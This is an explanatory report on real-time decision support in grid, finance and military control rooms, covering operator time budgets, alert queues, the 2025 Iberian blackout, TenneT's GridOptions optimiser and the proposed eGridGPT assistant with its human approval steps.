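# Real-time decision support for infrastructure operators: latency, situational awareness and human oversight of automated responses

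## What is real-time decision support, and who uses it?

Real-time decision support is software that monitors data from a working system, warns its operators when something looks wrong, and often proposes a remedy. Power companies, banks, exchanges, railways, air traffic services and armed forces all use it. The operator is the person on shift who is responsible for keeping the system within its limits, such as a grid controller, payments supervisor or battle manager. A decision-support tool informs or advises the operator, who decides what to do. In an automated response, software acts without waiting for anyone's approval. Most workplaces use both.

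Few people do these jobs compared with the number who depend on them. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, count 180 transmission operators (companies, not individuals) and 18 reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions, for the North American grid. One grid company, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages power for more than 27 million customers from about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

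### An ordinary alert in three workplaces

Anderson and colleagues work through a grid alert on a synthetic training network in which three parallel lines join two substations. The operator's display shows line 3 in white, which means it is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 as thick green bars, each loaded to about 70% of its thermal limit. Nothing is over its limit, but an experienced operator recognizes that if either line fails, the other must carry both loads, about 140% of its limit. Protective relays would then disconnect it, and the failure could spread into a blackout.

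The operator checks the mental estimate of a 40% overload against a second display, where software has already simulated the same loss and shows an overload of 34.8%. A lower figure makes sense because, in a meshed network, some of the lost line's power flows along other routes. If both lines carried exactly 70%, the simulated figure implies that about 93% of the lost flow moved to the remaining line (70 + 0.93 × 70 ≈ 135). The operator then looks for a remedy, first by switching equipment in or out, which costs nothing, then by changing generator output, which costs money. Cutting off customers is the last resort. The operator tests the chosen steps against the current state of the grid and other possible failures, then sends them to the reliability coordinator for approval.

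A payments supervisor at a large bank monitors the central bank account it uses to settle with other banks. When money is leaving faster than it is arriving, software can project that the balance will fall below the bank's own minimum before the close and alert the supervisor. It suggests delaying non-urgent payments or borrowing against collateral until the evening. The supervisor can't tell from the projection whether a large incoming payment is merely late or the bank that owes it is in trouble, and has to work that out separately.

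In an air-defence post, the alert is a track on a screen. Two radars have picked up an aircraft that matches no flight plan, does not answer the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, and is descending towards a defended area. The software moves it up the list of threats and shows which missile battery could reach it. The battle manager first considers ordinary explanations, such as a failed transponder, an airliner off its route, or a flight plan filed late.

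In each of these scenes, the operator is reacting to a forecast of harm. The line has not yet failed, the account is still in credit and the aircraft has not attacked anyone. Some forecasts will be wrong however good the software is.

### From sensor to action

All three scenes follow the same eight steps. Sensing produces raw readings from meters, radars or ledgers. Data fusion combines readings from different sources into one picture, for instance by working out that two radar returns belong to the same aircraft. Detection compares the picture with a limit or a pattern of normal behaviour, and an alert presents the result to a person. A recommendation adds one or more possible actions. A decision follows, and then its execution, which may take a mouse click or, on the grid, a crew that drives to a remote site and turns a crank. In the last step, feedback, new readings show whether the action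 worked, and engineers can use the operator's choices and complaints to adjust the tool. Many tools cover only some of these steps; a plain alarm, for example, stops at the fourth, the alert.

There is some support for treating such different jobs as one kind of work. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) compared railways, air traffic and electricity in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. They found that the decisions and the criteria for judging a tool had much in common across the three fields, but the consequences of a decision were specific to each. They did not include finance or the military, so extending the chain to those fields is only a reasonable guess.

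The chain also describes the equipment more than the person. Expert operators usually consider one option at a time instead of waiting for a list to rank. Anderson and colleagues use a model that the psychologist Gary Klein first developed from studying firefighters. In this model, an experienced person recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one plausible action, imagines carrying it out, and moves on to another only if the first fails. Grid operators do the same, but they also use computer simulations to check their thinking. A recommendation therefore often reaches an operator who already has an answer in mind. Grid operators also tend to come from line crews or from naval reactor and power rooms, not from engineering degrees, and they are sceptical of new tools.

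### Some grid terms

The grid's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system brings measurements and switch positions in from the field and carries commands back out. Even a small or mid-sized transmission company collects thousands of measurements every few seconds. Some are wrong or missing, so a state estimation program computes the voltages and flows that best fit the readings and the physics of the network. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It removes lines, transformers and generators from the model one at a time, solving the power flows again each time and noting any broken limits. This checks for N-1 security, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element. Congestion arises when the flows that buyers and sellers of power want would overload a line, either now or after such a loss. The operator then has to reroute power or change which generators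 run.

Anderson and colleagues report that one run of contingency analysis may cover more than 9,000 cases for a region as large as the western interconnection of North America. The rules require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities do one every five minutes. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, describes these real-time assessments as checks on both existing and potential operating conditions. However, the usual software compares a steady state before equipment is lost with a steady state afterward, and assumes that the grid moves between them without dangerous swings. It also doesn't generally remove the equipment that would trip next, so it can show the first step of a cascade and miss the rest.

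### Where AI enters the chain

Contingency analysis is conventional engineering software that solves equations a person could write down. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is used mostly for forecasting and detection. ERCOT's review lists two such tools in use in August 2025. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags anomalies in market prices. The review also describes detection techniques, including the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Engineers train the network on normal operation. If it later reconstructs a reading badly, the reading is probably abnormal, and the operator gets an alert.

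Machine learning has made less progress in contingency analysis itself. Researchers have proposed AI methods for it since the 1970s, yet in 2024 Anderson and colleagues knew of few, if any, in utility control rooms. They say valid training data is hard to build because the grid's layout changes constantly as equipment goes in and out of service.

Optimisation, the search for the best action within a set of constraints, is part of the recommendation step. Grid companies have long used it to find the cheapest mix of generators that meets demand. GridOptions, a control-room tool, also uses it to give operators several remedies, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single answer to accept or reject.

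Large language models came last, and their most obvious use is in handling text. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), from a US national laboratory, proposed a language-model assistant for control rooms. The reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages at the time, in addition to regional and company manuals, and an operator may need to find the right paragraph during an emergency. Besides looking up text, the assistant would analyse procedures, suggest actions, test them on a simulated copy of the grid and recommend the best. The test they reported was much narrower, with the model matching equipment names between two databases that label the same equipment differently. A later presentation by Choi shows a related tool for SCADA alarms that runs on the utility's own computers.

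ERCOT's 2025 review describes language models as promising supporting tools under expert oversight. It lists concerns that the models had little training data on power systems, lacked safety guardrails, posed cybersecurity risks and handled physical principles poorly. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, which helps with some of these problems but does little for cybersecurity. A proposed action also still needs to be checked against the physics of the particular grid, which is presumably why the laboratory's design includes a simulator.

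### Situational awareness

All of these tools are meant to improve the operator's situational awareness. The standard account, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley in 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness* (Gooris, Peres and colleagues, 2022) gives a grid example that goes through all three in order.

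- **Perception.** The operator sees a pie chart on a transmission line and takes in its colour, its size and the percentage inside it.
- **Comprehension.** The operator puts those details together and understands that the line is carrying more than its limit.
- **Projection.** The operator foresees that the line will disconnect unless generation rises at the receiving end or falls at the sending end.

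The levels are useful in practice because different tasks require different ones. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline from the body that sets North American reliability standards, lists the levels each duty requires. For example, checking that the contingency analysis software is running requires only perception, while reworking the generation plan after a power station goes offline requires all three levels.

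Awareness can fail at the lowest level because of something as simple as the layout of a window. Gooris and colleagues tracked the eye movements of three people, all familiar with the simulation, as they ran a small simulated grid after a tornado had knocked out three lines. In the window for controlling a generator, participants spent about 16.8 seconds looking at the box where they typed the output they wanted, and about 3.6 seconds on the figures for what the generator could produce. They often asked for more than the generator could give, and got no extra power. Three participants prove little about operators in general, but the mistake is plausible. The official inquiry into the blackout of August 2003, which cut off more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada, named inadequate situational awareness as a contributing factor. Panteli and Kirschen, in *Situation awareness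 in power systems*, note the same factor in several other large disturbances around the world.

### Who chooses, and who acts

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they wanted designers to judge a system first by its effect on human performance, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors.

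Four things that happen in a grid control room come out very differently on this scheme:

| | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency analysis | Automatic | Automatic | Operator | Operator |
| eGridGPT, as proposed | Automatic | Automatic | Tool suggests, operator decides | Operator |
| Planned line switching | Automatic | Operator, with study tools | Operator | Operator |
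| Automatic generation control | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The sophistication of a tool's analysis is a poor guide to how much control it has over the grid. In the extreme case, contingency analysis solves thousands of simulated failures every few minutes without human help, but it cannot open a switch. Automatic generation control, much simpler software that adjusts power stations so that supply matches demand, acts continuously without operator approval. Choi and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant no means of carrying out its own suggestions, and they add that it cannot be legally accountable for them.

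In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models like this four-function scheme may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match practice. That is a good reason not to use the four functions to predict performance, but they are still useful for describing what a tool does.

A second set of terms, common in military debates, covers only the last two columns. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. (Researchers also use "out of the loop" for a different problem, when an operator has lost track of what the automation is doing.) Arguments about systems such as Maven, the US military's software for fusing data and finding targets, depend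 heavily on which of these labels is accurate.

The labels fit single actions better than whole workplaces, since all of them can apply in one control room. An operator who must approve a change in generation is in the loop. The same operator is on the loop for automatic generation control, and takes over by hand if it fails. Automatic reclosing, which reconnects a line after a brief fault, used to be the operator's job. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, count it among the tasks that control centres have automated in recent decades. A relay can disconnect a line and reconnect it before anyone has finished reading the alarm, so the operator is out of the loop for those moments, even though a person may formally still be watching.

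## How much time does an operator have to decide?

The range is enormous. A relay cuts off a faulty line before anyone can react, while a payments supervisor may have most of an afternoon to deal with a falling balance. In every case, the work between the event and the remedy has to fit into the time before harm occurs. This is the operator's time budget:

detection + computing + display + human decision + execution < time available

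Detection lasts from the event until software registers it. Computing includes working out the consequences and finding remedies, and display is the delay before the results reach the screen. The human decision includes reading, checking and phoning anyone whose consent the operator needs. Execution lasts until the action takes effect, which can be long after someone clicks a button.

Suppose a line can carry an overload for ten minutes before a relay disconnects it. Software takes 10 seconds to detect the overload, 3 minutes to compute remedies and 5 seconds to show them. The operator takes 4 minutes to choose, and a power station takes 5 minutes to change its output. The total is 12 minutes 15 seconds, which is too long. Computing the remedies twice as fast would save only 90 seconds, which isn't enough. Switching another line into service instead might take a minute, bringing the total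 down to 8 minutes 15 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they show that response time depends on the choice of remedy as well as the speed of the software.

A tool can also shorten one step of a decision and lengthen another. A language model might find the right emergency procedure in seconds, but an operator who reads 240 words a minute then needs 50 seconds to read a 200-word answer and more time to check it.

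### Typical times in the three sectors

The relevant times on a power grid alone range from milliseconds to hours. Spain's planning rules assume that a severe short circuit lasts 250 milliseconds, according to Rouco's *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (2026). On the day of that blackout, the quickest gas plant that Spanish grid controllers could find needed an hour and a half to start, according to the grid company Red Eléctrica's own account, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

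In the table, the finance and military times are rounded general figures, and individual systems differ.

| Sector | Event or step | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Short circuit, until protection clears it | 250 milliseconds | Planning rule cited by Rouco |
| Grid | New telemetry from the field | Every few seconds | Anderson and colleagues |
| Grid | Contingency study | Usually every 5 minutes, at least every 30 | Anderson and colleagues |
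| Grid | Starting a gas plant that is still hot | 90 minutes | Red Eléctrica |
| Finance | Exchange matches an order | Microseconds to milliseconds | General figure |
| Finance | Instant payment in euros reaches the payee | 10 seconds | EU payment rules |
| Military | Sea-skimming missile, from radar horizon to ship | About 80 seconds | 25 km at 300 metres a second |
| Military | Short-range ballistic missile in flight | A few minutes | General figure |
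| Military | Intercontinental ballistic missile in flight | About 30 minutes | General figure |

An exchange matches orders too quickly for a person to approve each match. EU rules give a trading firm's monitoring system five seconds to raise an alert, and an exchange that takes 100 microseconds per match could complete 50,000 matches in that time. A trading supervisor therefore sets limits in advance or stops the trading afterwards.

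The missile times are also upper limits, because warning begins only when a sensor detects the launch or the missile, and the defenders have to leave time for their interceptor to fly. A crew with 80 seconds of warning and an interceptor that needs 30 has 50 seconds left for everything else.

### Why the Iberian grid was hard to control

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before blacked out a European grid, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies.

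Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Producing it raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter and the voltage rises. So a controller who relieves a heavily loaded line also raises the voltage.

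Conventional power stations can counter this by absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in a fixed ratio to their power output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Grid controllers also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to switch them by hand.

### The half hour in which people could act

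Spanish voltages began to vary significantly, though within the permitted range, at 10:30 that morning. Two oscillations followed, in which voltages and power flows rose and fell rhythmically. Bialek puts the first between 12:03 and 12:08, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds, and the second between 12:19 and 12:22, with a swing about every five seconds. The control room therefore had about 30 minutes from the start of the first oscillation to the collapse, and about 14 from the start of the second.

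The controllers used that time to act. Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) gives clock times for many of their actions, including when they asked for help and when it was due:

| Action | Controllers asked at | Due to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cut exports to France by 800 MW | 12:04 | 12:07 |
| Put the direct-current link to France on constant power | 12:06 | 12:11 |
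| Cut exports to Portugal | 12:15 | 13:00 |
| Cut exports to France again | 12:19 | 12:20 |
| Cut exports to Portugal sooner | 12:20 | 12:30 |
| Start a gas plant in the south | 12:26 | 14:00 |

The delays ranged from 1 to 94 minutes, and most of the long ones had little to do with software. The Portuguese grid company at first wanted to keep the flow unchanged, and the gas plant needed time to start. Controllers could switch lines themselves, and they connected five high-voltage circuits at 12:07 and 12:08 and two more by 12:25.

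These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Extra lines and smaller exports meant less current on each line, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. Much of the export cut came from southern solar plants, which then also absorbed less reactive power. The oscillations had also briefly lowered voltages, so the controllers disconnected eight shunt reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. When the voltage began to rise after the second oscillation, they connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. Only three of these were among the eight disconnected earlier, and the other five of the eight do not appear again in the government's list. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

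The two official Spanish accounts disagree on the voltage trend at 12:30. The government describes a decline after a peak a few minutes earlier, whereas Red Eléctrica describes a continued rise. Both say the voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica maintains that at noon nothing could have "remotely predicted" what followed, and it treats damping the oscillations as the top priority once they appeared. That is a reasonable defence of each action at the time, but it comes from the company whose actions were under investigation.

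Rouco and colleagues take a less forgiving view. They measured how fast the voltage was changing, instead of its level, and found instability on 22 and 24 April and again on the morning of the 28th. It had disappeared by 5 May. They then simulated the grid as it stood at 12:30 to find how much generation it could lose before the voltage went out of control. At one southern substation the margin was 1,268 MW. It would have been 2,964 MW if the controllers had reversed the line and reactor switching they had done since noon. About 2,500 MW disconnected before the final collapse, so reversing the switching could have prevented it.

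Two power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned that work, and they had an interest in where the blame fell, since the investigators also criticised conventional power stations for absorbing too little reactive power. The simulation doesn't show that reversing everything would have been safe. The lines had been switched in to stop an oscillation that had already returned once, and switching them out again might have brought it back. But the result suggests that the controllers had a useful option at around 12:28, if they had known the margin was thin. They had time to act, but pv magazine reports that they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, which may have kept them from detecting the thin margin.

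### The 84 seconds in which they could not

At 12:32:00 voltages began to rise across the Spanish grid. According to the government's committee, one substation went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. The rest of the sequence, with times from ENTSO-E except where noted, was:

- **12:32:57.** A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- **12:33:16.** Plants in Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected.
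- **12:33:17.** Another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:19.** Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.
- **12:33:24.** The Spanish system collapsed, by Red Eléctrica's timing.

When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output also absorbed less, so the voltage rose and tripped more plants. The fastest losses came too quickly for anyone to follow. Red Eléctrica reports that one series of disconnections, totalling 834 MW, took 650 milliseconds.

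An operator had the best chance to act in the first 57 seconds, before the Granada transformer tripped. Voltage rose by 15 kV in that time, or about 1 kV every four seconds, so one new set of readings would have shown very little change. Red Eléctrica notes that voltage at some substations had risen by about 30 kV between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, and the worst result was the loss of two railway transformers. A controller who saw an 8 kV rise at 12:32:30 had therefore already seen larger ones that day.

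The earlier reactor switching shows roughly how long the remaining steps took. After voltages started rising at 12:22, operators connected the first reactor at 12:26, though they had no reason to hurry. They responded faster to the low voltage at 12:03, disconnecting the first reactors at 12:04. The log records these times only to the minute, but a response of about a minute would have taken all 57 seconds. It might have put one or two reactors in service at about 12:33:00, sixteen seconds before the larger losses began. That might have helped a little, but there was no time to see the effect and try something else. ENTSO-E concluded that the remaining reactors could not be connected in time because manual switching took too long.

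Automatic equipment acted fast enough but still failed. As plants disconnected, the grid's frequency fell, and automatic load shedding cut off pumps and customers to rebalance supply and demand. This is the standard remedy for low frequency, but reducing the load on the lines raised the voltage again. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel has since recommended automatic control of the reactors, which would respond quickly to the voltage problem.

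The official scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the panel's section on the scale. In the Spanish incident, the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, so it did not count, and neither did the oscillations. The scale is for reporting incidents afterwards, but a control-room alarm with the same thresholds would have given no warning of either problem.

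Other failures leave more time. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire took a 400 kV line out of service in the Czech Republic. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an unexpected fall in generation a couple of minutes later, which led to growing overloads. A prepared operator can carry out a plan in a couple of minutes, but probably can't work one out from scratch.

### Deciding earlier, with less information

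Some of the best ways to prevent the Iberian blackout required action hours beforehand. The gas plant that controllers called at 12:26 needed 90 minutes to start, so they would have had to call it by 11:02 to have it running at 12:32. The first significant voltage swings had started half an hour before that deadline.

Red Eléctrica had another chance to act after a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the previous evening. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that another unit replaced it overnight, but that on the morning of the 28th Red Eléctrica assessed the system's security and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Rouco's simulations suggest that running more plants would have helped considerably. With the power stations that ran two days later, including five gas plants in Andalusia, the margin at the same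 substation would have been 2,758 MW instead of 1,268 MW, nearly as much as from reversing the switching. But controllers that morning would have had to spend money on plants they had no clear reason to think they needed.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, found the same trade-off in Dutch grid operations, where forecast uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as real time approaches. They had operators think aloud as they worked during two sessions in the control room of TenneT, the transmission company for the Netherlands and much of Germany. They argue that an AI tool should work with the operator differently at each stage, and they designed a pattern for each one.

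In the real-time scenario, a line has just failed and the operator needs one plan quickly. The operator first looks at the remedies that earlier N-1 calculations produced, then restricts the search to one region and sets a time limit of five minutes. The software checks which remedies would still work if a second element failed, and the operator picks one. The operator contributes by narrowing the problem, which also speeds up the computing.

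In the intraday case, software predicts congestion later in the day, but the forecast could still change. The operator notices that the same substation layout appears in most of the good plans, fixes that layout, and asks the software to optimise the rest. After a few rounds, the operator has a set of plans to use one after another as congestion builds. The software keeps testing these plans against new forecasts and alerts the operator if they stop working.

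A day ahead, different weather forecasts lead to different predictions of where congestion will appear and how bad it will be. The operator picks two forecasts that differ, has the software find remedies for each, and tests each remedy against the other forecast. Even if a remedy works under both, the operator may wait before carrying it out.

This is a design study, so it doesn't show that operators who use these patterns make better or faster decisions. The five-minute limit is part of a scenario, not a measured response time. Two of the three authors work at TenneT, so they know the job well but also have a stake in the tools.

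The Iberian case also shows that uncertainty does not always fall as real time approaches. A fall is plausible for congestion, which depends largely on weather and demand, but it was much less true of Spanish voltages at 12:32. The government's committee attributes 317 MW of the generation lost in the following 55 seconds to units smaller than 1 MW, many of them on rooftops and invisible to the grid company even in real time.

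### What faster computing can do

When computing takes up much of the time available for a decision, speeding it up helps a great deal. At TenneT's Dutch operation, a European intraday security analysis took longer to run than the required interval between results, according to DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). If a study is due every 15 minutes and takes 20, operators either skip some runs or work with results that get older through the day.

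In April 2026 TenneT announced ReFlow, an in-house system that splits such work into many calculations and runs them in parallel. The calculations use PowSyBl, open-source grid software that the French transmission company RTE originally developed. ReFlow made standard security processes at least ten times faster, and TenneT took five months to get from the start of the project to the first production release.

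Computing ten times faster shortens only part of the decision. If computing takes 20 minutes and the operator takes another 10, the total falls from 30 minutes to 12, and even instant computing would save only two more. The extra speed may be better used to run more studies, for example to check whether a remedy for one problem causes another elsewhere. That is what went wrong in Spain, although ReFlow's main engine checks steady states and would not have simulated the oscillations. TenneT designed the system to accept additional engines for dynamic studies.

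### When alerts wait for a person

All these budgets assume that the operator can turn to an alert as soon as it appears. If other alerts are already waiting, some of the time budgeted for the new one passes before the operator gets to it.

A standard model of a queue with one operator shows how long. Let s be the average time the operator takes to handle an alert, and u the share of the operator's time that alerts keep busy. If N alerts are already there on average when a new one arrives, the average time T to clear the new one is s × N for those ahead of it plus s for itself. N is also the arrival rate multiplied by T, so s × N equals u × T. This gives T = s + uT, or

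T = s / (1 − u)

With two minutes of handling per alert, the results are:

| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to clear an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes |

When alerts increase from 24 to 28.5 an hour, the operator's workload grows by less than a fifth, but each alert takes four times as long from arrival to resolution. At 30 an hour, the operator never catches up.

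Human review can cause long delays by itself. Suppose a manager tells an operator who gets 24 alerts an hour to spend 18 more seconds checking each one. Handling time rises from 2 minutes to 2.3, the operator is busy 92% of the time, and the average time to clear an alert rises from 10 minutes to nearly 29. If the operator is already overloaded, a small saving per alert can also shorten delays considerably. At 28.5 alerts an hour, a tool that cuts handling time from 2 minutes to 1.5 reduces the average time to clear an alert from 40 minutes to about 5.

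The model assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that one person takes alerts in order and never drops any. Most of these assumptions fail in real control rooms. If every alert took exactly two minutes, the averages would be 6 and 21 minutes instead of 10 and 40. But one grid fault can set off dozens of alarms together, and such bursts make queues longer. If ten alerts arrive at the same moment, the last one waits 18 minutes before the operator looks at it.

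The figures are also long-run averages. When an operator is busy 95% of the time, the queue takes days to build up to its average length, so an operator who starts an eight-hour shift with nothing waiting will usually do better than 40 minutes. Operators who inherit a backlog from the previous shift won't have that advantage.

Most control rooms avoid the longest delays by showing operators urgent alerts first. That works as long as the software ranks the alerts correctly. The 8 kV voltage rise at 12:32 on 28 April would probably not have ranked near the top, because the voltage was still within limits.

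## What do AI tools in grid control rooms do?

A controller who wants to relieve an overloaded line has to find an action that works and check that it won't cause trouble elsewhere. Grid companies and laboratories are building two kinds of AI tool to help. Optimisers search a very large number of possible actions for good ones. Assistants based on large language models take a question in plain English, run the company's engineering software and explain the results. So far, the optimisers mostly work on plans for the next day, and the assistants meant for live emergencies are prototypes.

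### How GridOptions searches for remedies

TenneT built GridOptions to relieve overloaded lines by changing how the grid's lines connect (its topology). A large substation often has two busbars, heavy conductors to which the lines attach, and a switch called a coupler that joins the two busbars. Opening the coupler separates the lines on one busbar from those on the other, so power takes different routes.

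*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version that covers nine substations on the Dutch 110 kV grid and allows at most three open couplers at once. Even this small problem has too many combinations for a person to check. If six lines meet at each substation (an invented figure), there are 25 ways to divide them between two busbars with at least two on each, as the tool requires. Splitting up to three of the nine substations then gives about 1.3 million topologies. Checking each topology for every hour of a day makes about 32 million cases, not counting simulations of failures.

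The tool starts in the evening with forecasts of generation and demand for the next day. It discards any topology in which one failure would cut off part of the network. For each remaining topology, it calculates the normal flows and runs a contingency analysis. It uses a DC load flow to do this quickly, a simplified calculation that treats voltages as fixed and ignores reactive power.

The next filter, which the designers call Tetris selection, favours topologies that stay within limits for long stretches. The program first picks the longest-lasting one. It then finds the hour with the fewest picks, adds the longest-lasting topology available at that hour, and repeats until every hour has enough choices.

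GridOptions then combines topologies into plans for the whole day. Each move from one hour's topology to the next has a penalty, and the best plan is the sequence with the lowest total. The penalty combines five aims: low line loading in normal conditions, low loading after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and little switching at each change. These aims conflict because more switching often allows lower loading, and there is no objectively right way to weigh them against each other.

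The tool therefore draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best plans for each set. A simplified example with two aims shows why the weights matter. Let the cost of a plan be

w × peak loading in % + (1 − w) × number of switching actions

| Plan | Peak loading | Switching actions | Cost at w = 0.1 | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0 | **9.9** | 49.5 | 89.1 |
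| B | 90% | 2 | 10.8 | **46.0** | 81.2 |
| C | 86% | 8 | 15.8 | 47.0 | **78.2** |

Each plan scores best at one of the three weights. Keeping all of these plans, instead of fixing the weights in advance, is a simple form of multi-objective search.

That still leaves far too many plans, and many are nearly identical. So the tool groups them by which substations they switch and keeps a few from each group, choosing the best on each aim, the best on average, and those with the fewest switching times. This is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for good solutions of different kinds instead of the top few overall. Only the 20 to 30 plans that remain go through a full AC load flow, which includes voltage and reactive power, in the commercial simulator that TenneT's operators already use.

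The operator sees a table that lists, for each hour, the highest line loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of couplers to open. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. In one example, the default plan kept all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it works, but the table showed overloads after a failure in many hours. An alternative that switched two substations in the morning removed all but one of these overloads. The operator can use the table to weigh the reduction in overloads against the extra switching and a more divided network.

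There is no machine learning in any of this, although the designers list it as one way to speed up the search.

### Why it shows several plans

An operator may have information that the software lacks, for instance that a crew is working at one of the substations. If the software recommends several options that use different substations, the operator can probably still find one that works, rather than having to refuse a single recommendation and start again.

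*Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this argument on two standard test grids. The researchers generated 100 switching arrangements at a time, all within 5% of the lowest generating cost, and scored them on criteria the optimiser ignored. On the larger grid, most of the alternatives beat the cheapest arrangement on a measure that penalises heavily loaded lines. But few or none beat it on how many switches an operator would have to change, or on whether the operator could safely change them one at a time. Feeding the top ten back into the search generally produced better alternatives on the criteria plotted. Formulas scored the arrangements in place of operators, so the test is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for the claim about people.

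They also criticise GridOptions itself for applying different aims at different filtering stages, which makes it hard to work out how much each aim influenced the final list. That matters if an operator asks why a familiar plan is missing.

Viebahn and colleagues concluded that a new set of plans every day could overload operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The full search also took longer than the hour or so that operators could accept. In the first deployment, engineers therefore ran the search offline on past days and used a fixed shortlist of plans, which they would update perhaps once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Each day, the tool tested only that shortlist against the new forecast, which is much less ambitious than a fresh search every night but gives operators plans they already know.

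According to the developers, fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. This figure does not measure how often operators accepted the plans.

The reliance on DC load flow is a bigger limitation. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey that Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) published in December 2025, explains that designers use it because a full AC calculation takes 18 times as long on a network the size of Britain's. The DC result is usually within 1–2% of the AC one, but errors can reach about 25%, and a DC search can't look for ways to fix a voltage problem. GridOptions' final AC check can reveal that a plan would cause a voltage problem, but only after the search has ended. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, a tool like this might have found good ways to relieve a loaded line, but some of them would have raised the voltage, as the controllers'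 own switching did.

### Assistants that call other software

eGridGPT, the proposed control-room assistant, comes from the US laboratory formerly known as NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi and colleagues set out the process in eleven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The operator asks a question while live measurements and contingency results stream in.
2. The language model reads both and drafts possible actions, which the operator can't yet see.
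3. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, tests the drafts, and only the workable ones go forward.
4. The operator can add a complication, such as a communications failure, and the twin runs the cases again.
5. Another filter removes actions that could cause a major outage, for instance by disconnecting a critical line.
6. The operator reviews what is left and decides.

The assistant can use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about procedures. Software searches the utility's manuals and logs for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, so the answer can be based on those passages instead of similar material from the model's training data.

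Choi and colleagues use only open models that a utility can run on its own computers. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a later presentation from the same laboratory, says this is because NERC's security rules currently allow no cloud service. Others read the rules less strictly. ERCOT thinks some definitions may need revision before protected equipment can use the cloud. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant cloud applications. Whether utilities can use the cloud affects how capable the assistants can be, since the strongest models generally run in their makers' data centres.

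The eGridGPT report describes only one test, the equipment-name matching, which took the model about a minute and takes staff several weeks. The laboratory then used the matched names to update a planning model to match live conditions, and simulated one event on it. The flow on a major transmission path and the frequency at one substation closely matched those in a simulation from the real-time model. This lets planners start their studies from actual grid conditions, but it doesn't show that the assistant gives good advice in an emergency. In Kroposki's slides, the laboratory's prototype alarm tool prompts the operator for a yes or no before it reruns a power flow or changes generation. The slides list fully automating the link between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step.

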